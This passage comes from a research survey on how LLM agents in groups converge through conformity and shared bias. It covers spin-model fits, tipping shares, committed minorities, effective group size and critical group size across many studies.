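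*Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) measured bias and conformity separately at each temperature. Copies of a small model were arranged on a square grid, and each chose "yes" or "no" after being told the current states of its four neighbours. Raising the temperature lowered both bias and conformity, but at different rates in Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral-7B. Bias was far stronger than conformity in all three. At the lowest temperature, the estimates for Llama imply that an agent would choose "yes" about 94% of the time even if all four neighbours said "no".

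The choice of labels probably explains part of that bias. De Marzo and colleagues found that models strongly prefer "yes" to "no" but only mildly prefer one of the letters k and z to the other. De Nobili swapped the labels in half of the runs, which balances the overall average but leaves the preference within each run. Bias may therefore be less dominant in debates about ordinary questions. Still, temperature affects more than conformity, and *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games (2026)* notes that the field lacks a theory connecting the randomness of a model's sampling to group consensus.

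### Steep curves without conformity

A steep change in agreement could come from conformity, from a bias that fades quickly as temperature rises, or from both. Without conformity, the spin model reduces to m = tanh(H/T), a smooth curve that also runs from near-unanimity at low temperature to weak agreement at high temperature. Researchers can't use a plot of agreement against temperature to distinguish these explanations unless they have measured H separately.

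Phi-4-mini's agreement fell abruptly around a temperature of 0.2, even though its estimated conformity was close to zero. De Nobili also measured how quickly the fluctuations in m at this point grow with the size of the grid. The exponent was 1.75 ± 0.13, and the standard model of a magnet on a square grid has exactly 1.75. Llama and Mistral had exponents of 1.02 and 2.01. De Nobili regards the match for Phi-4-mini as a coincidence, due to a bias that vanishes over a narrow range of temperatures. That explanation may be incomplete, because truly independent agents should have an exponent of 0. Combining runs with swapped labels might have added to the fluctuations.

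A phase transition should become sharper as the group grows. Okawa's paper shows this sharpening in simulations of the equations. The experiments with language models show a crossover like the one the equations predict for a small group, but a smooth response without any underlying transition could produce a similar crossover.

Conformity is easier to detect if you hold the model and temperature fixed and vary what the peers say. De Marzo and colleagues did this for ten models in groups of 50. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the probability that an agent joined a side rose along a tanh curve as that side's lead grew. The groups then behaved much as the fitted values of J implied. All 20 groups of GPT-4 Turbo agents reached full agreement, and none of the 20 groups of Claude 3 Haiku agents did. A small lead will grow under any smooth response curve, not just tanh, that treats the two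 options alike and has a slope greater than 1 at an even split.

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of peer influence in a richer setting. The study ran 9,600 groups of 32 agents for eight rounds, using GPT-4o-mini, Gemma-3n-E4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Agents exchanged an answer and one supporting reason with peers that the prompt labelled as friendly or unfriendly. A logistic equation like the one above, with separate strengths for friendly and unfriendly links, predicted agents' next answers with 75% to 86% accuracy, on a scale where copying the current answer scores 50%. When the equation left out peer influence, its predictions were close to chance for three of the four models.

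The equation was about as accurate (80% to 82%) on groups of 64 agents, half of them GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so influence between peers isn't confined to small or old models. Its accuracy for these groups was lower, at 67% to 70%, when it predicted all eight rounds from the private answers. Repeated runs with the same agents, question and links often ended differently.

El and colleagues conclude that their groups are below a "critical social temperature", where conformity is strong enough to sustain agreement. This temperature is a parameter they vary in simulations of the fitted equation and is unrelated to the sampling temperature. Their result supports Okawa's claim that groups can be in the range where conformity amplifies a lead, but it doesn't show that raising the sampling temperature would move groups out of that range.

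### Models that lean away from the majority

Okawa's conformity estimates for the GPT models were negative. In the spin model, such agents tend to move away from the majority. With J = −0.8 and h = 0.1, a group would settle with 53% of agents on the favoured side, compared with 55% if each agent chose alone. If J falls below −1 and all the agents revise at once, the group can switch sides every round. A negative λ cannot meet the condition λρN/T ≈ 1.

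The negative estimate for GPT-4.1 Nano is a serious problem for the explanation, because some of Okawa's main examples of biased consensus on the two artificial tasks come from that model. If its conformity is negative, its agents must agree at low temperature because they share a bias and answer with little randomness, and reading one another's answers should have reduced that agreement. The investment and judging groups also consisted of GPT models, though the negative estimates may not apply to them, because their tasks were different and the investment agents read whole portfolios. Even so, the experiments on artificial tasks don't establish that conformity drove the bias in these groups.

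The estimates also conflict with those of De Marzo and colleagues, in which GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o clearly followed the majority. The two studies used different models and instructions. De Marzo and colleagues asked agents which opinion they wanted to support, whereas Okawa told them to update their answer, which may have encouraged them to change it. Neither paper tests this explanation. But De Nobili reports that changing the prompt can greatly alter the balance between bias and conformity, so any estimate of J probably depends on the prompt as well as the model.

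### From biased agreement to wrong answers

These experiments show how a preference can spread through a group, but their tasks have no correct answer. Choosing O rather than I isn't an error, however many agents agree on it, and always giving the support role to Jane may be unfair but can't be marked wrong. The same process would spread a mistake if the agents leaned towards a wrong answer. Whether they do depends on the question. A shared lean towards the right answer is also a bias in the equation, and conformity would amplify it just as readily.

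The judging task bears on accuracy because Okawa compares the agents' choices with those of human annotators. Bias is still different from error. If the annotators usually preferred GPT-4's response, a group of GPT-4 judges that always chose its own model's response would look strongly biased but be right most of the time, while a group of GPT-3.5 judges with the same habit would usually be wrong.

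El and colleagues test this more directly with competition mathematics problems, each with one right and one wrong option. For all four models, wrong majorities became right more often than right majorities became wrong. The agents apparently saw only their peers' latest messages, not their own previous answers, so without messages each round would have repeated the private attempt. The improvement is therefore hard to attribute to extra attempts alone. In the fitted equation, peers with the right answer had more influence than peers with the wrong one, perhaps because they gave better reasons. Okawa's equation has no such difference, since every peer on a given side has the same influence.

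On political statements, which had no answer key, the majority in El and colleagues' groups moved from left to right more often than from right to left.

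## The share of correct starters a group needs

When agents conform strongly, a group can settle on either of two answers, depending on how many agents start on each side. In the spin model with strong conformity (J = 1.5) and a slight shared lean towards one option (h = 0.1), a very large group ends with 95% of its agents on the favoured option if more than about 40% start there, and with only 10% there if fewer do. A group with two stable outcomes like these is bistable, and the starting share that separates them is its tipping share.

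A tipping share below one half helps the group when the favoured option is correct. In that case, a group that starts with 45% of its agents correct reaches a correct majority during the debate, although a vote on the private answers would have been wrong. When the favoured option is wrong, the correct answer needs more than 60% of the agents at the start, so a group that starts with 55% correct loses its correct majority.

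The spin model doesn't explain the value of a real group's tipping share. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, tried to calculate it from single agents' responses before running any groups.

### From one agent's response to the next round

Fukushima asked Llama-3.1-8B to judge climate claims as true or false in 31,824 separate queries. Each query contained up to twelve messages from supposed fellow panellists, in varying mixtures of right and wrong. With R right messages and W wrong ones, the probability of a correct answer was roughly

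P(R, W) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), where u = 0.725 + 0.419R − 0.568W.

Under this formula, the agent is right 67% of the time when it receives no messages. Wrong messages affect its answer more than right ones do, so when it receives five of each, it is right slightly less than half the time.

The next step turns this response into a prediction for a group. Let x be the share of agents that are correct now, and suppose that every agent reads k messages, each of them correct with probability x. The expected share in the next round is

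x(next) = Σ C(k, R) xᴿ(1 − x)ᵏ⁻ᴿ P(R, k − R), summed over R from 0 to k.

If each agent reads ten messages, a group that starts with 40% correct falls to 33% and then 22%, while one that starts with 60% correct rises to 67% and then 76%. The table gives the resting states and tipping shares that follow from these average coefficients.

| Messages each agent reads | Wrong resting state | Tipping share | Correct resting state |
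|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | none | 82% correct |
| 6 | none | none | 94% correct |
| 7 | 8% correct | 38% | 96% correct |
| 10 | 1% correct | 50% | 99% correct |

When each agent reads four or six messages, the group ends mostly correct however many agents start out correct. An agent is right 0.7% of the time after reading ten wrong messages but 18% of the time after reading four, because its own lean towards the right answer has more influence when it reads fewer messages. Enough agents therefore return to the right answer to bring others back, even when the whole group is wrong.

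The formula gives each message the same weight no matter how many the agent reads, as does Estornell and Liu's account of repeated answers. The measured weights were smaller when the agent read more messages. One correct message multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 8 when it was the only message, but by about 1.3 when it was one of twelve. A logistic formula with constant weights had a typical error of 12 percentage points against the measurements. Dividing each weight by 1 + 0.9k reduced that error to 5 points.

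In the group experiments, agents read different numbers of messages. For each agent, a program went through the other 31 in random order and accepted each as a source with a probability that fell as the agent's list of sources grew. With constant weights, the full calculation predicted that the wrong resting state would disappear once agents read fewer than 6.4 messages on average. With shrinking weights, the limit was 5.8. Fukushima registered the 6.4 figure before running any groups, in a time-stamped file in the project's own records rather than with an outside registry.

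### The registered prediction fails

The test used 32 copies of Llama-3.1-8B and four false climate claims, such as "Sea level rise is decelerating". Fukushima assigned the starting answers so that between 12.5% and 75% of the agents were correct. In each of eight rounds, every agent wrote a two-sentence message supporting its current answer, then read its sources' messages and answered immediately, without reasoning. In the main test, the agents weren't told their own previous answer at this step. The average number of messages an agent read ranged from just under four to about ten. There were 1,414 runs, including additional checks.

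A run counted as correct if at least 60% of the agents were right at the end, and as wrong if at most 40% were. The correct side won fewer than half of the runs at every combination of starting share and reading level. Even when 75% of the agents started correct, it won only 28% to 45% of the time, depending on how much they read. Under Fukushima's criterion, the wrong resting state would have disappeared if groups that started with at most 25% correct ended wrong in fewer than 20% of runs. That rate fell as predicted, from 98% when agents read ten messages to 75% when they read just under four, but it stayed far above the 20% limit.

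Eight rounds were too few for a clean test, because groups move slowly when a resting state has only just disappeared. In the constant-weight calculation with six messages, a group that starts with 20% correct eventually reaches 94%, but after eight rounds it is only at about 37% and still counts as wrong. Fukushima's eight-round simulation of the registered model didn't fall below the 20% limit until agents read about five messages. But at just under four messages, the same simulation predicted wrong endings in 0.1% of these runs, and the observed share was 75%, so the time limit can't explain the gap.

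Most of the error came from the agents' initial leans. Without messages, the log-odds of a correct answer averaged 0.94 on the 17 claims used to measure the response, but only 0.16 to 0.55 on the four claims the groups debated, where an agent on its own was right 54% to 63% of the time. In an inbox of eight, each wrong message lowered the log-odds by 0.51 and each right one raised them by 0.31, so four of each lowered them by 0.8. After reading an evenly split inbox, an agent with the average lean on the 17 claims would still be right slightly more than half the time, but on the debated claims it would be right only 35% to 44% of the time.

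When Fukushima repeated the calculation with the four measured leans and the same message weights, it gave a wrong resting state and no correct one for three of the claims, and a tipping share of about 70% at most reading levels for the fourth. This matches what the groups did, but Fukushima made the calculation after seeing the results. In 11 of the 12 conditions that started with at least 62.5% correct, the groups also finished 5 to 17 points more correct than simulations of the single-agent rule. Fukushima didn't identify what in the exchange slightly favoured the right answer.

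### A pull towards affirming the claim

All four debated claims were false, as were 16 of the 17 used to measure the response. Wrong messages therefore nearly always affirmed the claim, so their extra influence could have come from their content or from the answer "true" itself. Training may also have already inclined the model toward the false answers.

Fukushima separated these explanations with two further experiments, again recording predictions in advance. In one, groups debated three true claims and finished mostly correct whatever share of agents started correct, even when it was only 12.5%. The averages ranged from 67% to 100% correct. If wrong content were inherently more persuasive, these groups should have ended up wrong.

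In the other experiment, groups debated reversed versions of the four false claims, so the correct answer was now "true". For example, "Sea level rise is decelerating" became "Sea level rise is not decelerating". The groups ended with 98% to 100% of the agents correct, whatever share started out correct. With the original wording, they had averaged between 0% and 28% correct when up to 62.5% of the agents started out correct. A tendency to affirm whatever the claim says explains both results. Stored beliefs about sea level can't, because the model would have had to believe both that the rise was slowing and that it wasn't.

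One of the four reversals was looser than the others because it replaced "a non-problem, or even a benefit" with "a problem, and not a benefit". Its result matched the rest, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

Not all models show this tendency. For Llama-3.1-8B, affirming messages had 1.44 times the pull of denying ones on the original 17 claims, and 1.94 times on the four false claims and their reversals. For Llama-3.3-70B, the ratio on those eight claims was 1.03, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 1.64. The larger model answered seven of the eight correctly without any messages. Fukushima didn't test groups of the larger model, and with only eight claims, the difference between the two models is barely significant. The models also differ in generation, not just size.

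### Tipping shares in a second model

Groups of Qwen3-8B had measurable tipping shares. Fukushima measured the single-agent response for each claim with 336 queries and used it to predict what 32 agents would do. The main comparison covered eight claims at two reading levels, with 16 runs in each of the 16 conditions.

| Claim | Predicted, 8 messages | Observed, 8 messages | Predicted, 5.5 messages | Observed, 5.5 messages |
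|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56% | 56% | 58% | 62% |
| B | 43% | 50% | 40% | 44% |
| C | 41% | 44% | 41% | 37% |
| D | 27% | 18% | 29% | 31% |
| E | 19% | 25% | 12% | 12% |
| F | 9% | none | 3% | 1% |
| G and H | none | none | none | none |

The calculation correctly predicted whether there would be a tipping share in 15 of the 16 conditions. The exception was claim F with eight messages, where it predicted a tipping share of 9%, just above the lowest starting share tested (6.25%), but groups had none. In the 11 conditions where groups had a tipping share, the prediction was off by an average of 4 percentage points. The 1% observed for claim F with fewer messages is extrapolated from a single wrong run.

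On claim A, a group that started with a narrow correct majority could still end up wrong, while on claim E a correct minority of a quarter of the agents or fewer could persuade the rest. An earlier experiment with four claims found even higher tipping shares. For a true claim about the stability of sea levels during human civilisation, the predicted tipping share was 70% to 71% and the observed one was 69% to 75%. Across both experiments, groups of the same size using the same model needed between about a tenth and about three quarters of their agents to start correct, depending on the claim.

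The number of messages mattered much less. Going from eight to 5.5 moved the predicted tipping share in the table by at most 7 points. Shrinking weights would produce this result, because under the fitted formula the combined pull of a unanimous inbox is only about 5% weaker with 5.5 messages than with eight. For one reversed claim in the earlier experiment, however, the tipping share disappeared. With eight messages, the predicted share was 37% and the observed share was 35%. With 5.5, the prediction was that the groups would always end correct, and they did from every starting share tested, down to 12.5%.

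These results are stronger evidence than the explanation of the Llama failure because the predictions used no group results. The test was still not fully registered, because Fukushima fixed the rule for choosing the eight claims in advance but later recalculated the predictions with an improved method, which changed the classification in one of the 16 conditions. The rule also favoured claims expected to have a tipping share. With 16 runs per condition, each observed value has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. All the claims concerned climate. The agents gave snap judgements, and agents that reason at length might respond differently.

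### Why observed starting shares can mislead

Fukushima assigned the starting answers, but in most studies the agents form their own. A plot of final outcomes against starting shares can then appear to show a tipping share where there is none. Suppose 70% of the agents start correct on an easy question and the group always ends correct, while 30% start correct on a hard one and the group always ends wrong. The plot would show a change at around 50%, but the group might have reached the same final answer to each question whatever answers the agents were given at the start.

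El and colleagues' public dataset of mathematics debates illustrates the problem. It contains 6,400 groups of 32 agents, covering 40 questions, four models, ten communication networks per question and four repeats of each combination. When Fukushima plotted outcomes against the share of agents that started with the correct answer, each model appeared to have a tipping share. The table shows the tipping shares for groups on random networks, with 95% intervals that account for similarity between groups on the same question.

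| Model | Apparent tipping share | Interval | Variation in starting share that lies between questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 40% to 58% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 37% to 56% | 94% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 29% | 16% to 42% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14% | up to 37% | 86% |

For three of the models, the share of group members that started with the correct answer depended almost entirely on the question. Groups that started about 40% correct almost always ended correct on some questions and almost always ended wrong on others. On one easy question, groups that started 15% correct ended correct in all 32 runs. Within a single question, the correlation between starting share and outcome was only 0.04 to 0.27, compared with 0.32 to 0.85 across questions.

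Gemma's groups hardly differed in their starting shares on any given question, so the correlations could be low even if starting shares had a strong effect. To measure that effect, an experimenter has to vary the starting answers while keeping the question fixed.

The same problem affects Li and colleagues' finding that collapsed debates had usually begun with more disagreement. A hard question can cause both the disagreement and the collapse, so having one more agent start with the correct answer might help less than the finding suggests.

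The reanalysis also weakens the explanation that groups improved in mathematics because peers with the right answer had more influence. The fitted equations of El and colleagues gave right messages 1.16 to 1.71 times the weight of wrong ones. Fukushima estimated the weights directly from how agents' answers changed after reading their peers' messages. The resulting ratios were between 0.90 and 1.18, and none differed significantly from 1. In this analysis, the groups improved mainly because the agents themselves leaned towards the right answer.

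### Agents that never change their answer

A tipping share counts agents that start on one side but can later be persuaded to leave it. Agents that never change their answer have more influence, because they push in the same direction every round. In the spin model, suppose S such agents join N ordinary ones. The ordinary agents then respond to an average answer of

(Nm + Ss)/(N + S),

where m is the ordinary agents' average answer and s is +1 or −1, depending on the side the fixed agents support.

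If 50 ordinary agents with the same conformity and lean as in the opening example have settled on the favoured option, a one-off change of answers would tip the group only if it left more than 30 of them on the other side. According to the large-group equation, adding eight agents that always support the other side would also be enough. If the group had settled on the disfavoured option, three agents that always support the favoured one would bring it back. The smallest number of these fixed agents that can tip a group is the critical committed minority. It differs from both the tipping share and f*, the largest share of flawed agents that a vote without discussion can absorb.

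| Threshold | Agents it counts | Who can revise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tipping share | Those that start correct | Everyone | 56% to 62% for Qwen3-8B on claim A |
| Critical committed minority | Those that never change their answer | Everyone else | 3 or 8 added to 50 in the spin model |
| Voting threshold f* | Those with unreliable private answers | No one | 37.5% if they are always wrong and the rest are 80% accurate |

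The misinformed agents in Becker and colleagues' debates don't count as a committed minority, since some of them gave up the wrong answer after reading their peers' responses.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested such minorities in groups of 50 ordinary agents. They used nine models, including Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Agents chose from a list of the others' opinions, as in the earlier study by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia. They revised their opinions one at a time, without seeing any reasons or their own previous answers.

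They fitted the spin model to the agents' choices, writing β for the strength of conformity and βh for the shared lean. The group is bistable if β is greater than 1 and h, in either direction, is smaller than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

This limit is about 0.14 at β = 1.5 and 0.27 at β = 2, so with stronger conformity a group can settle on the disfavoured side despite a stronger lean towards the other. By this test, more than 60% of the opinion pairs were bistable for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues then started groups with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side, using 20 pairs for each model. The formula correctly predicted whether most groups would stay there or return to the favoured side.

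The outcome depended heavily on which two opinions the group was choosing between. Given "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", Gemma groups that started evenly split always moved to the first. When 30% started on the first, some groups settled on the first and others on the second, and when 10% did, nearly all settled on the second. Given "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the groups moved to renewable energy from every starting share tested. De Marzo and colleagues call an outcome against the group's own lean "collective misalignment", but most of these pairs have no correct answer, so such an outcome isn't the same as a factual error.

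De Marzo and colleagues then added stubborn agents to groups of 50 ordinary Gemma agents and later removed them. On the gender pair, 35 stubborn agents changed the group's opinion, and the change lasted after they left. On the energy pair, even 225 had no lasting effect. The paper reports these numbers as 70% and 450% of the ordinary agents, which is 41% and 82% of the whole group. For some bistable pairs, fewer than five stubborn agents were enough.

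The researchers looked for the critical numbers by gradually increasing and then reducing the number of stubborn agents on each side. The results clustered around the values predicted from β and h. However, the researchers allowed only 50 updates between each change and the next measurement. If each update involved one agent, as in the main experiments, each agent revised only about once on average. Some groups may have changed late because they were slow to respond, which would make their opinions look more firmly held than they were.

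Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, found an even wider range for conventions. Their agents met in random pairs, and each chose one of two letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't, so following others was the sensible strategy. Each agent could see its own last few interactions. Once everyone used the same letter, the researchers added committed agents that always used the other one.

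The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% with Llama-3-70B, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67% with Llama-2-70B, which is a majority. Ashery and colleagues cite theoretical predictions of 10% to 40% and an experiment with people that found a threshold of 25%. For language models, the threshold also depended on which letter the group had agreed on. Each model's groups were more likely to adopt one particular letter when they started without a convention, and overturning an agreement on that letter took more committed agents.

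Llama-3.1-70B agents without any history chose Q and M almost equally often (49% and 51%), so this strength didn't come from their first choices. After a match, they nearly always kept their letter, and after a mismatch they nearly always switched. But in the third interaction, an agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time, while an agent with the letters reversed chose Q only 45% of the time. Over repeated meetings, this difference favoured M. Llama-3.1-70B groups that began in complete agreement on their weaker letter switched to the stronger one without any committed agents.

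## How group size changes the result

The effect of adding agents to a group depends partly on whether they make the same mistakes. If each agent is right 80% of the time and errs independently, going from five agents to eleven raises the accuracy of a majority vote from 94.2% to 98.8%. If they always give the same answer, the vote stays at 80% accuracy however many join. If they read one another's answers, group size may also change how strongly each agent follows the rest, and so how alike their answers become.

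### A formula for redundant votes

The effective size of a group depends on the correlation between its members, which may change as the group grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, assume that the correlation follows ρ = cN^(−β), where c and β are constants to be estimated. Putting this into the formula for effective group size gives

N_eff = N/(1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β)).

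(The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, who measured how the pull per person on a rope falls as more people join in.)

The exponent β determines how the effective size grows in large groups. If β is 0, the correlation is the same at every group size and the effective size can't exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size grows without limit, but only in proportion to N^β. If β is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to N.

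| Agents | c = 0.85, β = 0 | c = 0.33, β = 0.25 | c = 0.33, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 1.2 | 5.9 | 22.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 752 |

For 30 agents, the value in the first column is 30/(1 + 0.85 × 29), or about 1.2. In the second column, 30^(−0.25) is about 0.427, so the value is 30/(1 + 0.33 × 29 × 0.427), or about 5.9.

Bertalanič and Fortuna estimated c and β from groups of up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-8B. The groups answered questions from MMLU-Hard, GPQA Diamond and GSM-Hard. Debate was compared with solitary revision and with unrelated responses of similar length, the same two controls as in *The Cost of Consensus*. The table gives the effective size of a group of 30 Qwen agents, calculated from the fitted c and β.

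| Condition | MMLU-Hard | GPQA Diamond | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private answers | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| Debate | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Own answer only | 1.2 | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| Unrelated responses | 1.5 | 1.8 | 6.3 |

On the mathematics problems in GSM-Hard, debate made the answers much more alike, while revising without peers made them slightly more varied. On the two multiple-choice tests, the private answers were already almost uniform. On MMLU-Hard, 30 agents produced no more variety than one, whether they debated or never communicated, though Bertalanič and Fortuna emphasise the result for debating agents. They also state that independent samples have a correlation of zero by construction, which their own estimates for private answers contradict. The agents again had to answer before giving reasons, which may have reduced the variety.

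### Variety and accuracy

These effective sizes measure the variety of the answers, not how often agents are wrong together. Bertalanič and Fortuna calculate the Shannon entropy H of a group's answers in bits and take 2^H as the effective size. Ten agents that split evenly between two answers have an effective size of 2. If all ten agree, the effective size is 1, whether they are right or wrong.

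On multiple-choice tests with four options, the measure 2^H can't exceed 4, even if a thousand agents guess independently. A ceiling on MMLU-Hard or GPQA Diamond is therefore inevitable in large enough groups. Its presence isn't evidence that agents influence one another, and only its height is informative.

Answers to GSM-Hard have no such limit, since there are endless possible wrong numbers. But the extra variety did little for accuracy. A single Qwen agent was right about 10% of the time. Voting after revision raised this by 18.2 percentage points when agents saw only their own answers, with an effective size of about 5.8, and by 16.4 points when they debated, with an effective size of about 1.8. When Bertalanič and Fortuna calculated the effective size from whether each answer was right or wrong, it reached a ceiling on GSM-Hard under every condition. Most of the extra variety must therefore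 have consisted of different wrong numbers.

On all three benchmarks, the accuracy of debate and solitary revision differed by less than 5 points according to an equivalence test. On GSM-Hard, agents that read unrelated responses gave answers nearly as varied as those of agents that saw only their own, so the second attempt explains that variety better than the text they read. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, unrelated text made answers more varied, but it may have done so by distracting the agents. A higher effective size can therefore come from new mistakes as well as from independent judgement.

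More capable models tended to have lower effective sizes. Qwen3-8B, reasoning at length before answering, scored 87.2% alone on MMLU-Hard, and groups of five had an effective size of 1.02 after debate. Qwen2.5-32B also had lower ceilings than the 7-billion-parameter version on all three tests. Agents that are usually right will usually agree, so a low effective size here means that extra agents added little variety, not that the groups performed badly. Bertalanič and Fortuna recommend three to five agents that revise alone for questions that one agent usually gets right, and suggest about ten for harder questions.

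### Forecasts from small groups, and mixed teams

If the formula holds, a developer can test a few small groups and estimate the effective size of a large one. Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted c and β to groups of 2, 3 and 5, then predicted the results for groups of 7 to 30. The average error was 5.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, 11.9% for Llama and 5.8% for Ministral.

Assuming that the correlation never changes (β = 0) gave errors of 8.3%, 14.1% and 6.6%, so the exponent improved the average forecast only slightly. The exponent helped mainly for GSM-Hard without debate, where variety kept growing. The formula also fitted all 44 combinations of model, task and condition with an R² of at least 0.97. However, the fitted quantity was the effective size divided by N. When effective size hardly changes, that ratio falls roughly as 1/N, so a close fit is easy to obtain.

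The forecasts don't directly predict accuracy. Results from a small group may show that the next 25 agents will mostly repeat its answers, but not whether those answers are right. Bertalanič and Fortuna estimate accuracy with a version of Condorcet's calculation that replaces N with the effective size. For mixed teams, this estimate was off by up to about 7 points.

Bertalanič and Fortuna's mixed teams had equal numbers of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama and Ministral agents. Compared with debates among Qwen agents alone, mixing raised the ceiling on effective size from 1.2 to 1.9 on MMLU-Hard, from 1.8 to 2.9 on GSM-Hard and from 1.2 to 1.8 on GPQA Diamond. They describe this as an escape from the hard ceiling, but β stayed near zero, so mixing raised the ceiling without removing it. On GPQA Diamond, all-Llama and all-Ministral groups also had ceilings of about 1.8, so replacing Qwen with either model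 would have helped as much as mixing did. On MMLU-Hard, mixed teams had a higher ceiling than any of the three models alone, with Llama and Ministral between 1.4 and 1.6.

### The size at which groups stop agreeing completely

Extra agents can also change how strongly each one follows the majority. De Marzo and colleagues measured this strength, called J in the spin model, with lists of different lengths. For most models, J eventually fell as the list grew. Each group began evenly split, and the options were arbitrary letters, so the results concern agreement rather than accuracy.

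A majority forms in a large group if J is above 1, but complete agreement takes more. At strong conformity, the resting share of dissenters is roughly e^(−2J), so a group of N agents has about Ne^(−2J) of them. Chance can easily remove the last dissenter once that number is about one, which gives the threshold

J ≈ ½ ln N.

The threshold rises with the number of agents, N, from about 1.7 for 30 agents to 2.2 for 80 and 3.5 for 1,000, while the measured J tends to fall. The critical group size is the N at which the two are equal. The time needed to reach full agreement grows with the logarithm of N below that size and exponentially above it, so in practice larger groups never agree completely.

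De Marzo and colleagues put the critical size at about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its critical size at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. They also simulated 150 Llama 3 70B agents that split into separate groups whenever they failed to agree. The groups kept splitting until they were small enough to agree, and one with 25 members agreed quickly. Across these older models, critical size rose steeply with scores on MMLU and other benchmarks.

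A group just above its critical size still has an overwhelming majority. At J = 1.7, about 96% of the agents are on one side, so a vote would give a clear result even though some agents always dissent. Group size would therefore affect a rule that requires unanimity long before it affected a majority vote. *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, AlphaGalileo's notice about the journal version of the study, warns that even when well-coordinated agents agree completely, their decision can be wrong.

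### Do agents misread long lists?

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* attributes the critical size to a limit on how well models read long lists of agents. It measures J again with six models, using the original prompt. When three quarters of the listed agents were on one side, the models joined that side regardless of the list's length. Some models followed a small majority less reliably as the list grew. J fell for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3.3-70B but stayed at about 1.9 for DeepSeek. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even small majorities almost perfectly at every size.

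The paper then adds each side's total to GPT-4o's prompt. With this change, the model's tendency to follow the majority no longer declined as groups grew, which suggests that the decline had come from difficulty working out the totals from a long list.

Two other results suggest otherwise. De Marzo and colleagues asked models which letter was most frequent in a list, with no mention of friends or opinions. On lists that were close to evenly split, GPT-4o's accuracy fell modestly, from 82.5% with 51 letters to 76% with 501. GPT-3.5 Turbo did better on the longest lists (80%), although it followed majorities poorly even in small groups. In a similar test in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, GPT-4o had only to name the more common opinion, and its performance didn't fall with group size. The paper counts this in favour of the reading explanation, because it rules out prompt length as the cause.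 But the result also shows that GPT-4o could find the majority in a long list when asked to. Perhaps agents can count well enough but don't do so when the prompt asks only which opinion they want to support.

The two papers also define critical size differently. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* defines it as the size at which J drops to 1 and no stable majority forms, and concludes that DeepSeek has no critical size because its J stays at 1.9. Under De Marzo and colleagues' rule, complete agreement would become impractical for the same model at e^(2 × 1.9), or about 45 agents. The two papers' critical sizes for GPT-4o (about 900 and 80) therefore can't be compared directly.

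### More peers, weaker influence from each

If each peer's influence stays the same, conformity should become stronger as a group grows. Okawa's equation has this property, and so does a theorem by Bertalanič and Fortuna. They suppose that each peer with the majority answer wins over a dissenter with probability a. A dissenter that reads k such peers in each of τ rounds keeps its answer with probability

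(1 − a)^(kτ).

Peers and rounds are interchangeable in this expression, so reading two peers for six rounds should have the same effect as reading four peers for three rounds. The theorem assumes that most agents already agree and that no agent leaves the majority.

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested this with Qwen2.5-7B. On GSM-Hard, in groups of ten, agreement (where 1 means unanimity) was 0.48 to 0.54 when the number of peers multiplied by the number of rounds was two, and 0.66 to 0.69 when it was twelve. Different combinations of peers and rounds with the same product gave fairly similar results. The evidence from MMLU-Hard is weaker. Agreement fell from about 0.97 before the discussion to about 0.89 at a product of twelve, although under the theorem it cannot fall.

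The same experiments show that a peer's influence depends on group size. On GSM-Hard, the estimated probability that one peer with a correct majority answer would persuade a wrong agent was 6.2% in groups of five and 1.4% in groups of 30. At these rates, if all the peers held that answer, four peers would persuade the agent 23% of the time and 29 peers would persuade it 34% of the time. If the probability had stayed at 6.2% per peer, 29 peers would have persuaded it 84% of the time.

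This largely reconciles the two accounts. Conformity increases with group size if the number of peers grows faster than each peer's influence shrinks, and decreases if it grows more slowly. In the mathematics debates, the number of peers rose about sevenfold while each peer's influence fell to less than a quarter of its earlier level, so their combined influence still increased. Among De Marzo and colleagues' agents, each peer's influence must have fallen faster. In Fukushima's Llama groups, the two effects nearly cancelled out, since a unanimous inbox had almost the same influence at different lengths. The tasks and prompts also differed, so there may be no single rule for all groups.

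### Collective bias in larger groups

Group size has a different effect when agents meet in pairs and so don't have to read a longer list as the group grows. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) used the same naming game as Ashery and colleagues, in which two agents score points if they choose the same word. The agents were copies of QwQ-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, and they chose between the two words in each of eleven pairs, such as "her" and "his".

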